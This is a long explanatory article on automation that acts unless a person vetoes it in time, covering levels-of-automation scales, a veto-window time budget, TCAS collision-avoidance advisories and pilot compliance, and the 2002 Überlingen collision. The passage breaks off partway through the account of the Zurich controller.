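# Time-critical decisions and automation that acts unless a human vetoes in time

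## What it means to let a machine act unless a person stops it

Some automated systems announce what they are about to do and then do it unless a person stops them first. Engineers build them this way where waiting for permission could be too dangerous, because the person may be busy or slow to respond. Aircraft, air-defence systems and industrial plants all use versions of this design, and so do software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. The person can refuse in each case, but how useful that is depends largely on how much time they have to do it.

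A small, familiar example is a computer that has just installed an update. It shows a box with a cancel button and a 60-second countdown to a restart. If the user does nothing, the computer restarts and any unsaved work is lost. The user may have much less than 60 seconds to cancel. If another program covers the box for the first 45 seconds, and the button stops working five seconds before the countdown ends because the computer has started closing programs, the user has only 10 seconds.

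Those 10 seconds are the *veto window*, the time between the moment a person can understand what the machine is about to do and the last moment at which stopping it still works. The window can be very short when the machine's action is hard to understand. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) discusses MCAS, the software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The manual did not mention it, and Boeing had not trained pilots to switch to manual override. A pilot in that position may have a working switch within reach and still have almost no veto window, because the window opens only once the pilot has worked out what is moving the aircraft.

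### The ten-level scale

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from undersea robotics. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) defined ten levels of automation for remotely operated robots. They did not think anyone could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such work, so they described the options between full manual control and full computer control. Most people know the scale from the shorter list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

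At level 1 of the shorter list the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 8 it acts and informs the person only on request, at level 9 only if it decides to, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. The levels that matter for vetoes sit in between:

- Level 5: the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
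- Level 6: the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".
- Level 7: the computer "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human".

If the person says nothing, the machine does not act at level 5 but does act at level 6, the restricted-time veto. At level 7 the person learns of the action after it is over.

People sometimes remember the 1978 table as more generous than this, and they are right. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original, which ran to three pages, and reproduced the wording of level 6: the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". (Their figure also has the computer reporting what it did only if the human asks. They spliced that in from level 8 for the sake of their own discussion, and it is no part of level 6.)

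The change from "plenty of time" in 1978 to "a restricted time" in 2000 affects which systems count as level 6. A machine that gives its operator half a second to stop it meets the 2000 definition but not the 1978 one. Plenty of time may have seemed a safe assumption in 1978 because undersea manipulation is mostly slow work, though that is a guess. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the 1978 description of level 6 implies a human who is watching the computer and can stop it, yet the table's list of functions has entries for approving and starting an action but none for stopping one.

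Level numbers need checking because sources define them differently. In the 2000 paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, the computer at level 5 acts only if the human approves. One online summary with the same title has it act "if the human does not intervene". The summary also makes levels 6 and 7 time-limited vetoes, so it omits the level at which the computer must wait for approval. AeroSafety World, a Flight Safety Foundation publication, lists eight levels, while Sheridan and Verplank listed ten. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' driving scale, level 5 means a car that needs no driver anywhere, so "level 5" without a named scale can refer to either full autonomy or a machine that needs approval for each action.

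### Consent, exception and the loop

Two older management terms describe the same boundary without numbers. Under *management by consent*, the automation acts only after a person approves the action, while under *management by exception* it acts on its own and the person steps in only to stop or change it. Level 5 is management by consent, and Level 6 is a form of management by exception with a built-in delay. Management by exception also includes machines that run continuously with a stop button and no countdown.

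*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005), a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, makes nearly the same distinction between "approval" and "override". Under approval, a subordinate submits a plan and cannot proceed until a supervisor accepts it. Under override, the subordinate proceeds until the supervisor intervenes, perhaps after an agreed lag. The machine could be in either role. Miller warns only about override that the intervention is not guaranteed to be timely, or to leave the system stable.

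He also points out that one job can mix several kinds of authority. In his example of a drone sent to photograph a target, the automation might need approval to launch an aircraft, have full authority to fly it there, and then only recommend how to take the picture. Describing the whole system as running by consent or by exception is therefore often too coarse, because each action has its own kind of authority and its own veto window if it has one.

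Writers on weapons and on AI tend to speak of a loop instead. A human is *in the loop* if the machine cannot complete the action unless that person acts, *on the loop* if the machine can complete it alone while the person watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the last phrase differently, to describe an operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing, usually after having nothing to do for a long time. An operator with full authority to stop a machine is therefore on the loop in the first sense, but may be out of the loop in the second when the machine needs to be stopped.

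### The time budget

The length of the window is a matter of subtraction. Start a clock when the danger first becomes detectable. Let H be the time until harm occurs, A the time the machine's action needs in order to work, and D the time already spent detecting the danger and displaying the warning. The veto window W is then

W = H − A − D

A is subtracted because the machine has to commit A seconds before the harm would occur, and a veto after that is too late. The formula assumes that the machine waits as long as it safely can and that nobody can stop the action once the machine has committed. The person has less time than W if the machine commits earlier than it must, and more if they can abort the action partway through. Any delay in the stop command itself is also subtracted.

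Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel has begun to climb, and the vessel will burst in 60 seconds unless it is vented. An emergency vent takes 15 seconds to bring the pressure down. The sensors take 3 seconds to detect the problem, and the control-room display takes another 2 to show it. That leaves an operator 60 − 15 − 5 = 40 seconds to act. Venting ruins the batch, so the operator is meant to rule out a faulty sensor first. This check takes 25 seconds, including pressing a button at the end.

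With 40 seconds available, the designer can use management by consent, because the operator can check and approve the action with 15 seconds to spare. If the reaction ran faster and nothing else changed, that margin would shrink.

| Time to harm | Veto window | Likely design |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 40 s | Consent: the vent opens once the operator approves |
| 40 s | 20 s | Exception: the vent opens unless the operator objects |
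| 22 s | 2 s | Full automation: the vent opens and the operator learns afterwards |
| 19 s | None (−1 s) | Full automation: the vent must open before the display appears |

Moving from consent to exception gives the operator no extra time. The window is 20 seconds under either design, and the check still takes 25. The move changes only what happens when time runs out. Under consent, the operator's approval comes five seconds too late for the vent to bring the pressure down, and the vessel bursts. Under exception, the vent opens, and if the sensor was faulty, the plant loses a batch for nothing. A designer who thinks a burst vessel is far worse than a lost batch will sensibly choose exception. But the operator gains no control. They can stop the vent only in cases they recognise quickly, and in the rest it opens automatically.

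Real operators do not all take 25 seconds, so a veto arrives in time only with some probability. People under pressure are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and either discount contrary evidence or fail to look for it. Both the variation and the bias make the 20-second case worse than calculated.

Under the 2000 wording, a designer could keep the cancel button at 2 seconds and still call the system level 6, but it would be more honest to call it full automation. Shneiderman lists airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons among devices for which "there is no time for human intervention or control". Since nobody can supervise such a device at the moment it acts, he wants people to focus on designing it carefully, testing it extensively and monitoring it in use. That seems right for an airbag, but whether it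 is right for every defensive weapon depends on H, which is a few seconds for some threats and several minutes for others.

The window depends on the speed of the threat and on A and D, and designers control A and D at least in part. If the vent in the example worked in 5 seconds instead of 15, the 22-second fault would leave the operator 12 seconds rather than 2. A faster machine action can therefore give the operator more time, provided the designer does not use the saving to have the machine act sooner. A short window also matters less where an action is easy to undo. Shneiderman gives the example of flash crashes, in which trading algorithms lose billions of dollars within minutes. With adequate logs of the trades, market managers can often repair the damage afterwards, which is not possible with a burst vessel.

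### What happens if the person does nothing

Operators often do nothing. They may agree with the machine, be halfway through reading the warning, or be unconscious, and the machine usually cannot detect which. The *default outcome*, meaning what happens if the person does nothing, therefore matters a great deal, and designers have three quite different options for it.

The machine may only advise. It warns the vessel's operator and recommends venting, but the operator has to open the vent. Management by consent differs only in that the machine opens the vent once the operator agrees. In both cases, if the operator doesn't respond, the vent stays shut and the vessel bursts.

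The machine may instead act unless a person vetoes the action in time. It can then prevent an explosion even when the operator is absent, but any lack of response is treated as agreement, even if the operator was about to object.

Alternatively, the machine may act only after the person's chance to do so has passed. Suppose the operator can also save the vessel by cooling it by hand, which takes 25 seconds to work and doesn't lose the batch. With 60 seconds to harm, the operator must start cooling by second 35, whereas the vent can wait until second 45. The machine waits until second 35 has passed and opens the vent only if nobody has started the cooling. An operator who starts cooling in time never has to deal with the automation, and the vent still opens if the operator has collapsed.

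This last-resort design is attractive because it takes very little away from the person, who could no longer have succeeded by the time the machine acts. But the machine's remedy must work faster than the person's. If the vent needed 30 seconds, it would have to open at second 30, when the operator still had five seconds left to start cooling, so the machine would again pre-empt the operator. Automatic emergency braking in cars roughly follows the last-resort pattern.

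### Criticism of the scale

The last-resort design fits the ten levels badly. The machine acts without asking and tells the person afterwards, which is level 7, yet it leaves the person more room to act than many level 6 systems do. The driving scale has a similar gap because it excludes automated emergency braking, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

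The main complaint against the ten levels is that they rank authority but leave out nearly everything else that determines whether a person can use it, including how long the person has, how much other work they are doing, and what information they can see. Miller observes that the levels describe how human and automation relate but include little about what each is doing. Johnson and colleagues doubt that the levels even rank authority reliably. A computer that gathers the options sits low on the scale, but if it also filters them, and the person has no other way of learning what they were, it is not obvious who holds the power. Similarly, an operator with a veto who sees only the machine's summary of a situation can refuse the action but has little to base a refusal on.

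Jamieson and Skraaning also object that the levels do not predict how well people perform. They re-examined a 2014 review of 18 experiments and found that only four had used anyone other than students. In those four, routine performance was better with more automation once, worse once, and not measurably different twice. Their own experiment, with licensed nuclear-plant operators in a full simulator, also found no difference in performance. Five studies are not many, and Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the review's scoring method, so the results leave the effect of the level uncertain rather than showing that it has none. But the practitioners they cite had reached similar conclusions. Several airlines wrote rigid level definitions into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, autothrottle and other automation in ways that cannot be ranked on a single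 scale.

Defenders of the scale reply that Sheridan and Verplank were describing a range of options and never offered a design method or a theory of performance. The evidence supports them. The table's original title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later expressed surprise that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". This answers Jamieson and Skraaning fairly well, since a description doesn't have to predict anything. It works less well as a defense of how the scale treats time. Even as a description, the 2000 wording of level 6 puts operators with 40 seconds and 2 seconds in the same category, which the 1978 wording did not.

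## Collision-avoidance advisories that leave the pilot in control

Airliners carry TCAS II, a version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that tracks other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. In its usual form it only advises. If the pilots do nothing, the aircraft carries on as before, so there is no machine action to veto. But the pilots still have only seconds to act, and the time budget works much as it does for a veto.

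The search for a collision-avoidance system began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Airlines and regulators wanted a last resort for when air traffic control failed to keep aircraft apart. They took decades to find a workable one, and Congress required TCAS II on larger airliners only after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

### From a radio reply to an instruction

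Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that automatically answers queries from air traffic control radar. TCAS sends its own queries about once a second and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, altitude and approximate direction. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the method in its 2011 booklet on TCAS II. TCAS works without equipment on the ground, but it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or broken, and it cannot tell pilots how to avoid one that does not report its altitude.

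From successive replies TCAS estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau:

tau = range ÷ closing speed

TCAS estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the range to the other aircraft by the closing speed. If range is in nautical miles and speed is in knots, multiplying the result by 3,600 converts it to seconds. TCAS also estimates when the two aircraft will reach the same altitude, and it generally alerts the pilots only when both times fall below a threshold.

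Time is a better trigger than distance because two miles is plenty between aircraft flying side by side but very little between those flying head-on. A time threshold alone fails when aircraft drift together slowly. Two aircraft 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres) apart and closing at 20 knots have a tau of 36 seconds, so a 35-second threshold would produce no warning. TCAS therefore adds a minimum distance, 1.1 nautical miles at cruising altitude, and a minimum height difference for aircraft whose altitudes are converging slowly or not at all.

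The pilots usually get two alerts. The first is a *traffic advisory*, in which a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and a display marks the other aircraft. The pilots should look for it and get ready, but they should not leave their assigned path because of this alert alone. If the danger persists, TCAS II issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), a spoken and displayed instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but never to turn.

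| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Resolution advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | None | None |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |
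| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 |

Slides the FAA presented in 2024 give the same ranges, 20 to 48 seconds for traffic advisories and 15 to 35 for resolution advisories. Longer thresholds would give pilots more time but also produce more unnecessary alarms, because many aircraft that seem to be converging 60 seconds out will turn or level off long before they would meet.

TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent by projecting the other aircraft's path and calculating how much separation each would produce. It avoids sending its own aircraft through the other's altitude if it can achieve the desired separation another way. It then generally selects the mildest instruction that will achieve that separation. The calculation assumes that the pilot will begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, accelerate vertically at a quarter of the force of gravity, and reach 1,500 feet a minute. If TCAS later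 strengthens or reverses the instruction, it allows the pilot only 2.5 seconds to respond.

When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two computers also have to avoid choosing the same direction. The first to identify a threat picks a direction and sends the other a message restricting it to the opposite one. Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number then reverses its choice. This rule is arbitrary, but it ensures that exactly one of them reverses. The computers keep exchanging messages every second, but neither can make its crew follow the instruction, as the Überlingen collision of 2002 showed.

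### A head-on encounter at 900 knots

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, somewhere above 20,000 feet. Each is doing 450 knots, so they close at 900. The traffic advisory sounds 48 seconds before they would meet, when they are 12 nautical miles apart. Thirteen seconds later comes the resolution advisory, at a range of

900 × 35 ÷ 3,600 = 8.75 nautical miles

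One crew hears "Climb, climb". If the pilot takes the full 5 seconds to react, 30 seconds remain. A climb of 1,500 feet a minute is 25 feet a second, so the aircraft would gain 750 feet in that time.

The real figure is a little lower because the aircraft needs time to reach 1,500 feet a minute. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a radar study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, calculate that this takes 3.1 seconds at the standard acceleration. The aircraft gains about 39 feet in that time and another 672 in the remaining 26.9 seconds, for a total of 711 feet. That is more than the 600 feet TCAS is designed to provide at this altitude, so the climb creates enough separation even if the other crew does nothing. If that crew descends just as promptly, the aircraft pass more than 1,400 feet apart.

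Gaining 600 feet takes about 25.5 seconds, including the time needed to reach the climb rate. In the time budget, H is 35 seconds, A is 25.5, and D is zero because the clock starts with the advisory, so the pilot has 9.5 seconds to start the climb. A pilot who takes 10 seconds gains only 586 feet. Those missing 14 feet would not cause a collision, and TCAS can respond to a slow start by calling for 2,500 feet a minute, so a delay beyond 9.5 seconds only begins to reduce the safety margin.

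Still, a pilot has time only to glance at the display and perhaps look for an aircraft nearly nine miles away, not to redo the computer's work. The 13 seconds after the traffic advisory are valuable because the pilot can use them to search for the other aircraft before there is anything to decide.

### Why the pilot flies the manoeuvre

TCAS advises the pilot rather than operating the controls itself, even though there is so little time to act. Much of the case for this design is in the FAA's account of why the pilot stays responsible. TCAS detects little besides transponders. It cannot detect an aircraft without one, and its instructions may conflict with the terrain, for example during an approach towards rising ground. A pilot may be able to see the aircraft or mountain that TCAS has missed.

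The FAA tells pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the flight or they can see the other aircraft and are sure of staying clear. Pilots who do not respond take on responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

In the FAA's safety studies, TCAS reduced near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, but it also caused some new ones. The benefit far outweighs the harm. Airlines and pilots would probably have been harder to persuade of that if TCAS had been flying the aircraft when the new ones occurred.

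Unnecessary alarms also do more harm when a machine acts on them, because a needless automatic climb takes an airliner off the altitude where the controller expects it, whereas a needless warning distracts the crew for a few seconds. The FAA and the airlines had already rejected several collision-avoidance systems in the late 1960s and early 1970s because they would have raised too many false alarms around busy airports. In the first airline trial of TCAS, on Piedmont Airlines in 1982, the displays were hidden from the pilots as a further precaution, and observers recorded how the system behaved over about 900 hours of scheduled flights.

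Leaving the choice to pilots also gave the designers useful feedback. Early versions of TCAS often instructed a descending aircraft to climb, or a climbing one to descend, when both aircraft were about to level off safely at adjacent altitudes. An autopilot would have followed all of these instructions, but pilots did not follow most of them, and controllers found it disruptive when they did. From version 7.0 onwards, TCAS in this situation first instructs pilots only to limit their vertical speed, and issues a stronger instruction if that does not work.

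### How often pilots follow the advisory

Pilots also disregard good advice, or follow it badly. The best recent evidence comes from Michalski and Drozdowski, who used a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. For 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, they compared the aircraft's vertical speed with what the TCAS advisory required. They left out shorter advisories because pilots have little chance to respond to them.

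The responses were scored in two ways. Method A, based on industry guidance, checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. Method B also allowed for the 5-second reaction and the standard acceleration.

| Method | Followed correctly, 8 seconds after the advisory | Followed correctly, 12 seconds after the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| A: required speed reached | 37.9% | 55.1% |
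| B: reaction and acceleration allowed for | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The choice of method matters even more when counting pilots who seemed to go the wrong way. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study published by the aviation safety site SKYbrary, gives the rate of these opposite responses as 34% by Method A and 1% by Method B, both at 8 seconds.

To see how the gap can arise, suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS issues an advisory to descend. The pilot reacts after exactly 5 seconds and pushes the nose down at the standard rate. Three seconds later the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 feet a minute, so a snapshot of its vertical speed would make a correct response look like an opposite one. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, so it would be a serious misreading of their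 data to claim that a third of pilots fly the wrong way.

By Method B, another 31.4% of crews were responding weakly at 8 seconds, moving in the required direction but too slowly. Together with the 55% who responded correctly, about 86% were following the instruction at least partly. This is more reassuring than the headline figures, but the results were worse for the advisories that demand the most of pilots. Correct responses to instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 33% by either method, whether measured at 8, 12 or 16 seconds. When TCAS strengthened or reversed an instruction, over half of the responses were wrong.

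The radar positions update only every 4 seconds, so the start of each advisory is uncertain by about that much, and the software that smooths the tracks can distort vertical speeds. Flight recorder data would settle many of the doubtful cases, but airlines rarely release it. The radar recordings are also no longer new, since EUROCONTROL published the first results from them in October 2020.

The study did not examine why pilots failed to comply, so its figures mix very different kinds of behaviour. A pilot who sees the other aircraft and decides to stay level, as the rules allow, looks the same on radar as one who stays level out of confusion.

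Poor training probably explains some of the failures. In EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots reported that training included the harder advisories, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30% of the time. Among pilots involved in an advisory that a crew did not follow, about 5% had received no TCAS training in the previous five years.

Some errors also came from the wording of the instructions, which pilots must be able to interpret quickly. An older one, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant to reduce the rate of climb or descent, but the wording didn't specify a reduction, and some pilots increased the rate instead. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off".

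Compliance looks better in the experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013). Pilots complied fully in 68% of runs and, on average, for 96.6% of an advisory's duration. Training helped, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. These results are hard to compare with the radar study's because the two studies scored compliance differently, and pilots in an experiment may well be expecting something to happen.

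Some crews never receive the advisory. A cockpit switch can limit TCAS to traffic advisories, which is useful after an engine failure, when the aircraft may be unable to climb as instructed. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of 122,068 airline flights spent at least five minutes in this mode at higher altitudes. They think most of the crews had selected it by mistake. Another 1,715 flights had no working TCAS.

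### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Under the normal procedure, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus instead equipped the A380 and A350 to enter the required climb or descent without any action from the pilot, partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or make mistakes.

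Airbus calls the function AP/FD TCAS, after the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to point the nose. When the autopilot is off, the pilot flies the advisory by following the flight director. When it is on, the autopilot flies the advisory without a countdown, and the pilot can take over. This is management by exception, because the aircraft now maneuvers to avoid the collision unless the pilot intervenes.

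In the 900-knot example, an autopilot that started climbing at once would gain about 836 feet in 35 seconds, 125 feet more than the standard pilot. It would also climb if the pilots were distracted or had misheard the instruction.

The pilot's veto is useful even though the autopilot acts without waiting for approval. The manoeuvre builds up gradually, and after five seconds the aircraft has climbed only about 86 feet. A pilot who has spotted another aircraft directly above therefore still has time to disconnect the autopilot and level off. But that pilot then has only 30 seconds left to deal with the original threat, and the other crew may already be descending, in which case descending too would be about the worst thing to do.

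Pritchett and Fleming's experiment suggests that pilots may use this veto at risky moments. Automatic advisories increased the number of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance when the instruction was to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because the autopilot seemed to be taking them towards the other aircraft. TCAS chooses a crossing manoeuvre only when staying on the same side would not give enough separation, so overruling it in these cases is especially risky.

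Airbus also reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace with a function called TCAP. Many unnecessary advisories occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned altitude while another is flying level 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. TCAS cannot detect that the first aircraft is about to level off. The FAA recommends slowing the climb or descent to between 500 and 1,500 feet a minute for the last 1,000 feet, but most pilots do not, partly because the autopilot's faster profile saves fuel.

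### What ACAS X changes

ACAS X is a family of successors to TCAS II. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) treats two of them, ACAS Xa and Xo, as accepted alternatives to TCAS II version 7.1 in Europe. Xa is the general-purpose version, and Xo adds modes for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. As of April 2025, Europe had not approved the other variants.

ACAS X differs from TCAS II mainly in how it picks an advisory. Engineers wrote the TCAS II rules by hand, as a large collection of thresholds and special cases. For ACAS X, they instead supply a statistical model of how aircraft move and assign a penalty to each bad outcome, with a very high penalty for a collision and lower ones for an unnecessary alert or a reversed instruction. A computer on the ground then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advisory with the lowest expected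 penalty in each situation. The results are stored in a table that the aircraft's computer uses in flight. The aim is to reduce unnecessary alerts without losing protection.

ACAS Xa still leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot. It issues the same kinds of vertical advisories as TCAS II, and a crew that responds late to TCAS II will probably respond late to ACAS Xa. If pilots ignore advisories because too many are needless, they may trust better-chosen ones more, but this has not been measured. ACAS Xr, a variant for rotorcraft, issues advisories earlier than TCAS II and can also command turns.

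### The gap near the ground

TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. On the night of 29 January 2025, a regional jet about to land at Reagan Washington National Airport collided with a US Army helicopter at around 300 feet, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the jet's TCAS had announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the impact, which matches the threshold for traffic advisories in the lowest altitude band. No instruction to climb or descend followed, because the jet was too low.

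The restrictions come in gradually as an aircraft descends. Below 1,450 feet, TCAS no longer issues advisories to descend faster, and below 1,100 feet it issues none to descend at all, because the aircraft might hit the ground. All resolution advisories stop at about 1,000 feet, and voice alerts stop at about 500. Climbing is not always a safe alternative, since some aircraft cannot follow a climb advisory with their flaps and landing gear down. Aircraft also routinely fly close together near airports, and nuisance alerts at low altitude were common enough that the designers revised the software in 1993 to reduce them.

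It is hard to say whether an advisory would have saved the jet. With the 15-second threshold that applies just above the cut-off, a standard pilot starting from level flight gains about 211 feet before the aircraft meet. A landing jet would gain less because it must first stop descending, but a much smaller change in height can be enough to avoid a collision. However, a system set to give such an advisory at 500 feet would also give it on many safe landings, and pilots would have to abandon the approach or get used to ignoring it.

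The jet's crew received only the traffic advisory. Under FAA guidance, pilots who receive one look for the other aircraft and stay on their assigned path unless they see it. The crew therefore had about 20 seconds to find a helicopter in the dark.

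## The Überlingen collision of 2002

On 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller told a crew flying over southern Germany to descend, and within seven seconds TCAS issued an advisory to climb. The crew descended. The crew of the other aircraft followed their own TCAS advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance.

The collision was between a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M, flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew, and a DHL Boeing 757, carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. All 71 people died. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation.

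Both aircraft were cruising at 36,000 feet on a clear, moonless night, on tracks that crossed at right angles. Germany had delegated control of this airspace to the centre in Zurich, where one controller was responsible for both aircraft.

### The last 50 seconds

| Time (UTC) | Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev down to 35,000 feet and mentions crossing traffic |
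| 21:34:54 | 38 | The Tupolev's instructor calls for a descent, and the crew begins it |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS issues "Climb, climb" to the Tupolev and "Descend, descend" to the Boeing |
| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS issues "Increase descent" to the Boeing |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller gives the Tupolev the wrong position for the Boeing |
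| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS issues "Increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev had barely begun to descend when its crew received the advisory "Climb, climb". Its flight recorder shows that the control column moved forward at 21:34:56, the same second as the advisory.

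EUROCONTROL simulations showed that the first pair of TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had issued no advisories, because the Boeing would have stayed level and the Tupolev would have passed beneath it.

The Tupolev's crew could even have prevented the collision by holding their altitude. Going by the vertical speeds stored in the Tupolev's TCAS computer, the Boeing had lost about 100 feet by 21:35:10 and was descending at close to 1,500 feet a minute. At that rate, it would have lost another 550 feet in the next 22 seconds and passed roughly 650 feet below the Tupolev.

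A pilot who ignores a TCAS advisory usually gives up only their own aircraft's part of the avoidance manoeuvre, and the other aircraft's part may be enough to prevent a collision. Flying against the advisory can cancel the effect of the other aircraft's manoeuvre as well. The freedom to refuse a TCAS advisory is therefore much more dangerous than the freedom to cancel an action that affects nobody else.

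TCAS did not reverse its advisories as the aircraft descended together. The version both aircraft carried could do so only when they were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two stayed within 100 feet of each other most of the way down. The designers had set this and other conditions because crews who received frequent reversals would stop trusting the system. EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with a modification developed before the accident. In the simulation, TCAS reversed the advisories, and the aircraft missed each other if the Boeing's crew followed the new one. Version 7.1 of TCAS II later improved the reversal logic.

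### Two commands in the Tupolev's cockpit

Five men were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The commander flew from the left seat, while an instructor on the right supervised him and, in the BFU's opinion, was in charge of the flight. A navigator and a flight engineer sat behind them, along with a copilot who had no duties on this leg.

The Tupolev crew had noticed the Boeing on the TCAS display more than two minutes before the collision and had been trying to locate it. Six seconds before the traffic advisory, the commander said he could see it, then pointed out that the display showed it at the same height. The crew therefore expected to have to take avoiding action, and the controller's order to descend fitted that expectation.

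The collision-avoidance system then announced, "Climb, climb." The copilot said, "It says 'climb'." The instructor, referring to the controller, replied, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?"

At 21:35:02 the commander pulled back on the control column, and the rate of descent stopped increasing. He may have been responding to the advisory or to the copilot, though the BFU thinks he was only steadying a descent he had begun rather sharply. A second later the controller repeated his order, and the discussion stopped.

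The controller had repeated his order because nobody had acknowledged the first one. The BFU attributes the crew's silence to their disagreement about what to do. The second order ended their hesitation, which had been the best chance of avoiding the collision. The Tupolev had lost less than 100 feet by then, and levelling off would still have left several hundred feet between the two aircraft. Instead the instructor acknowledged the order, and the commander pushed the Tupolev's column forward again until it was descending at more than 2,000 feet a minute.

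The crew had seven seconds to compare the two commands, from the TCAS advisory to the controller's repeated order. They had good reason to prefer the controller's, because he had radar, he had spoken first, and they were already doing what he asked. They had completed TCAS training, but only in a classroom and a parked aircraft, because their airline had no simulator with TCAS. According to the airline, its pilots had never encountered a TCAS event in flight.

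The Tupolev's crew also did not know that the Boeing's crew had an advisory to descend. Knowing this would have settled whether they should climb or descend. Their TCAS display showed the Boeing's position, relative height and vertical trend, but not the advisory its crew had received. They could see the Boeing's lights, but with nothing else in the dark sky for comparison, they could not reliably judge its height or path.

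The controller then made things worse by telling the Tupolev crew there was traffic at their 2 o'clock, ahead and to the right, at 36,000 feet. The Boeing was at their 10 o'clock, to the left, and had already descended to about 35,600 feet. The instructor searched the wrong part of the sky while the copilot told him the Boeing was on the left. When TCAS issued "Increase climb", only the copilot commented. The commander began to pull back on the control column five seconds before the collision and pulled hard in the last second.

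### What the Boeing's crew knew

Twelve seconds before the traffic advisory, the Boeing's copilot had handed the controls to the captain and gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit. The captain was alone at the controls when the command "Descend, descend" sounded. He disconnected the autopilot within about two seconds and was descending at 1,500 feet a minute about 12 seconds later. The copilot came back, saw the other aircraft and put on his headset at about the time of the "Increase descent" command, which the captain also followed. The BFU found that the crew had reacted correctly.

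The Boeing's crew were on the same radio frequency as the Tupolev, so they could hear the controller ordering it to descend. But his first order gave only a flight number and a target altitude, not a position. While carrying out a manoeuvre he had just begun, the Boeing's captain would have had to work out that this flight was the one on his display and that its crew was obeying the controller rather than TCAS.

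The crew told Zurich about the advisory 23 seconds after it sounded. The BFU considered this delay too long in general, but accepted that the radio channel had been busy and that the crew had reported it at the first opportunity.

### One controller at two workstations

The controller noticed the conflict late. He had until 21:33:49 to order the Tupolev down if the aircraft were to keep the required separation at an ordinary rate of descent, but he gave the order a minute later.

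Zurich had two controllers on the night shift, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15, under an unofficial arrangement that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller had an assistant who was not qualified to direct aircraft. The controller then also had to handle a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, using a different radio frequency and a different workstation. He moved between the two workstations on a wheeled chair.

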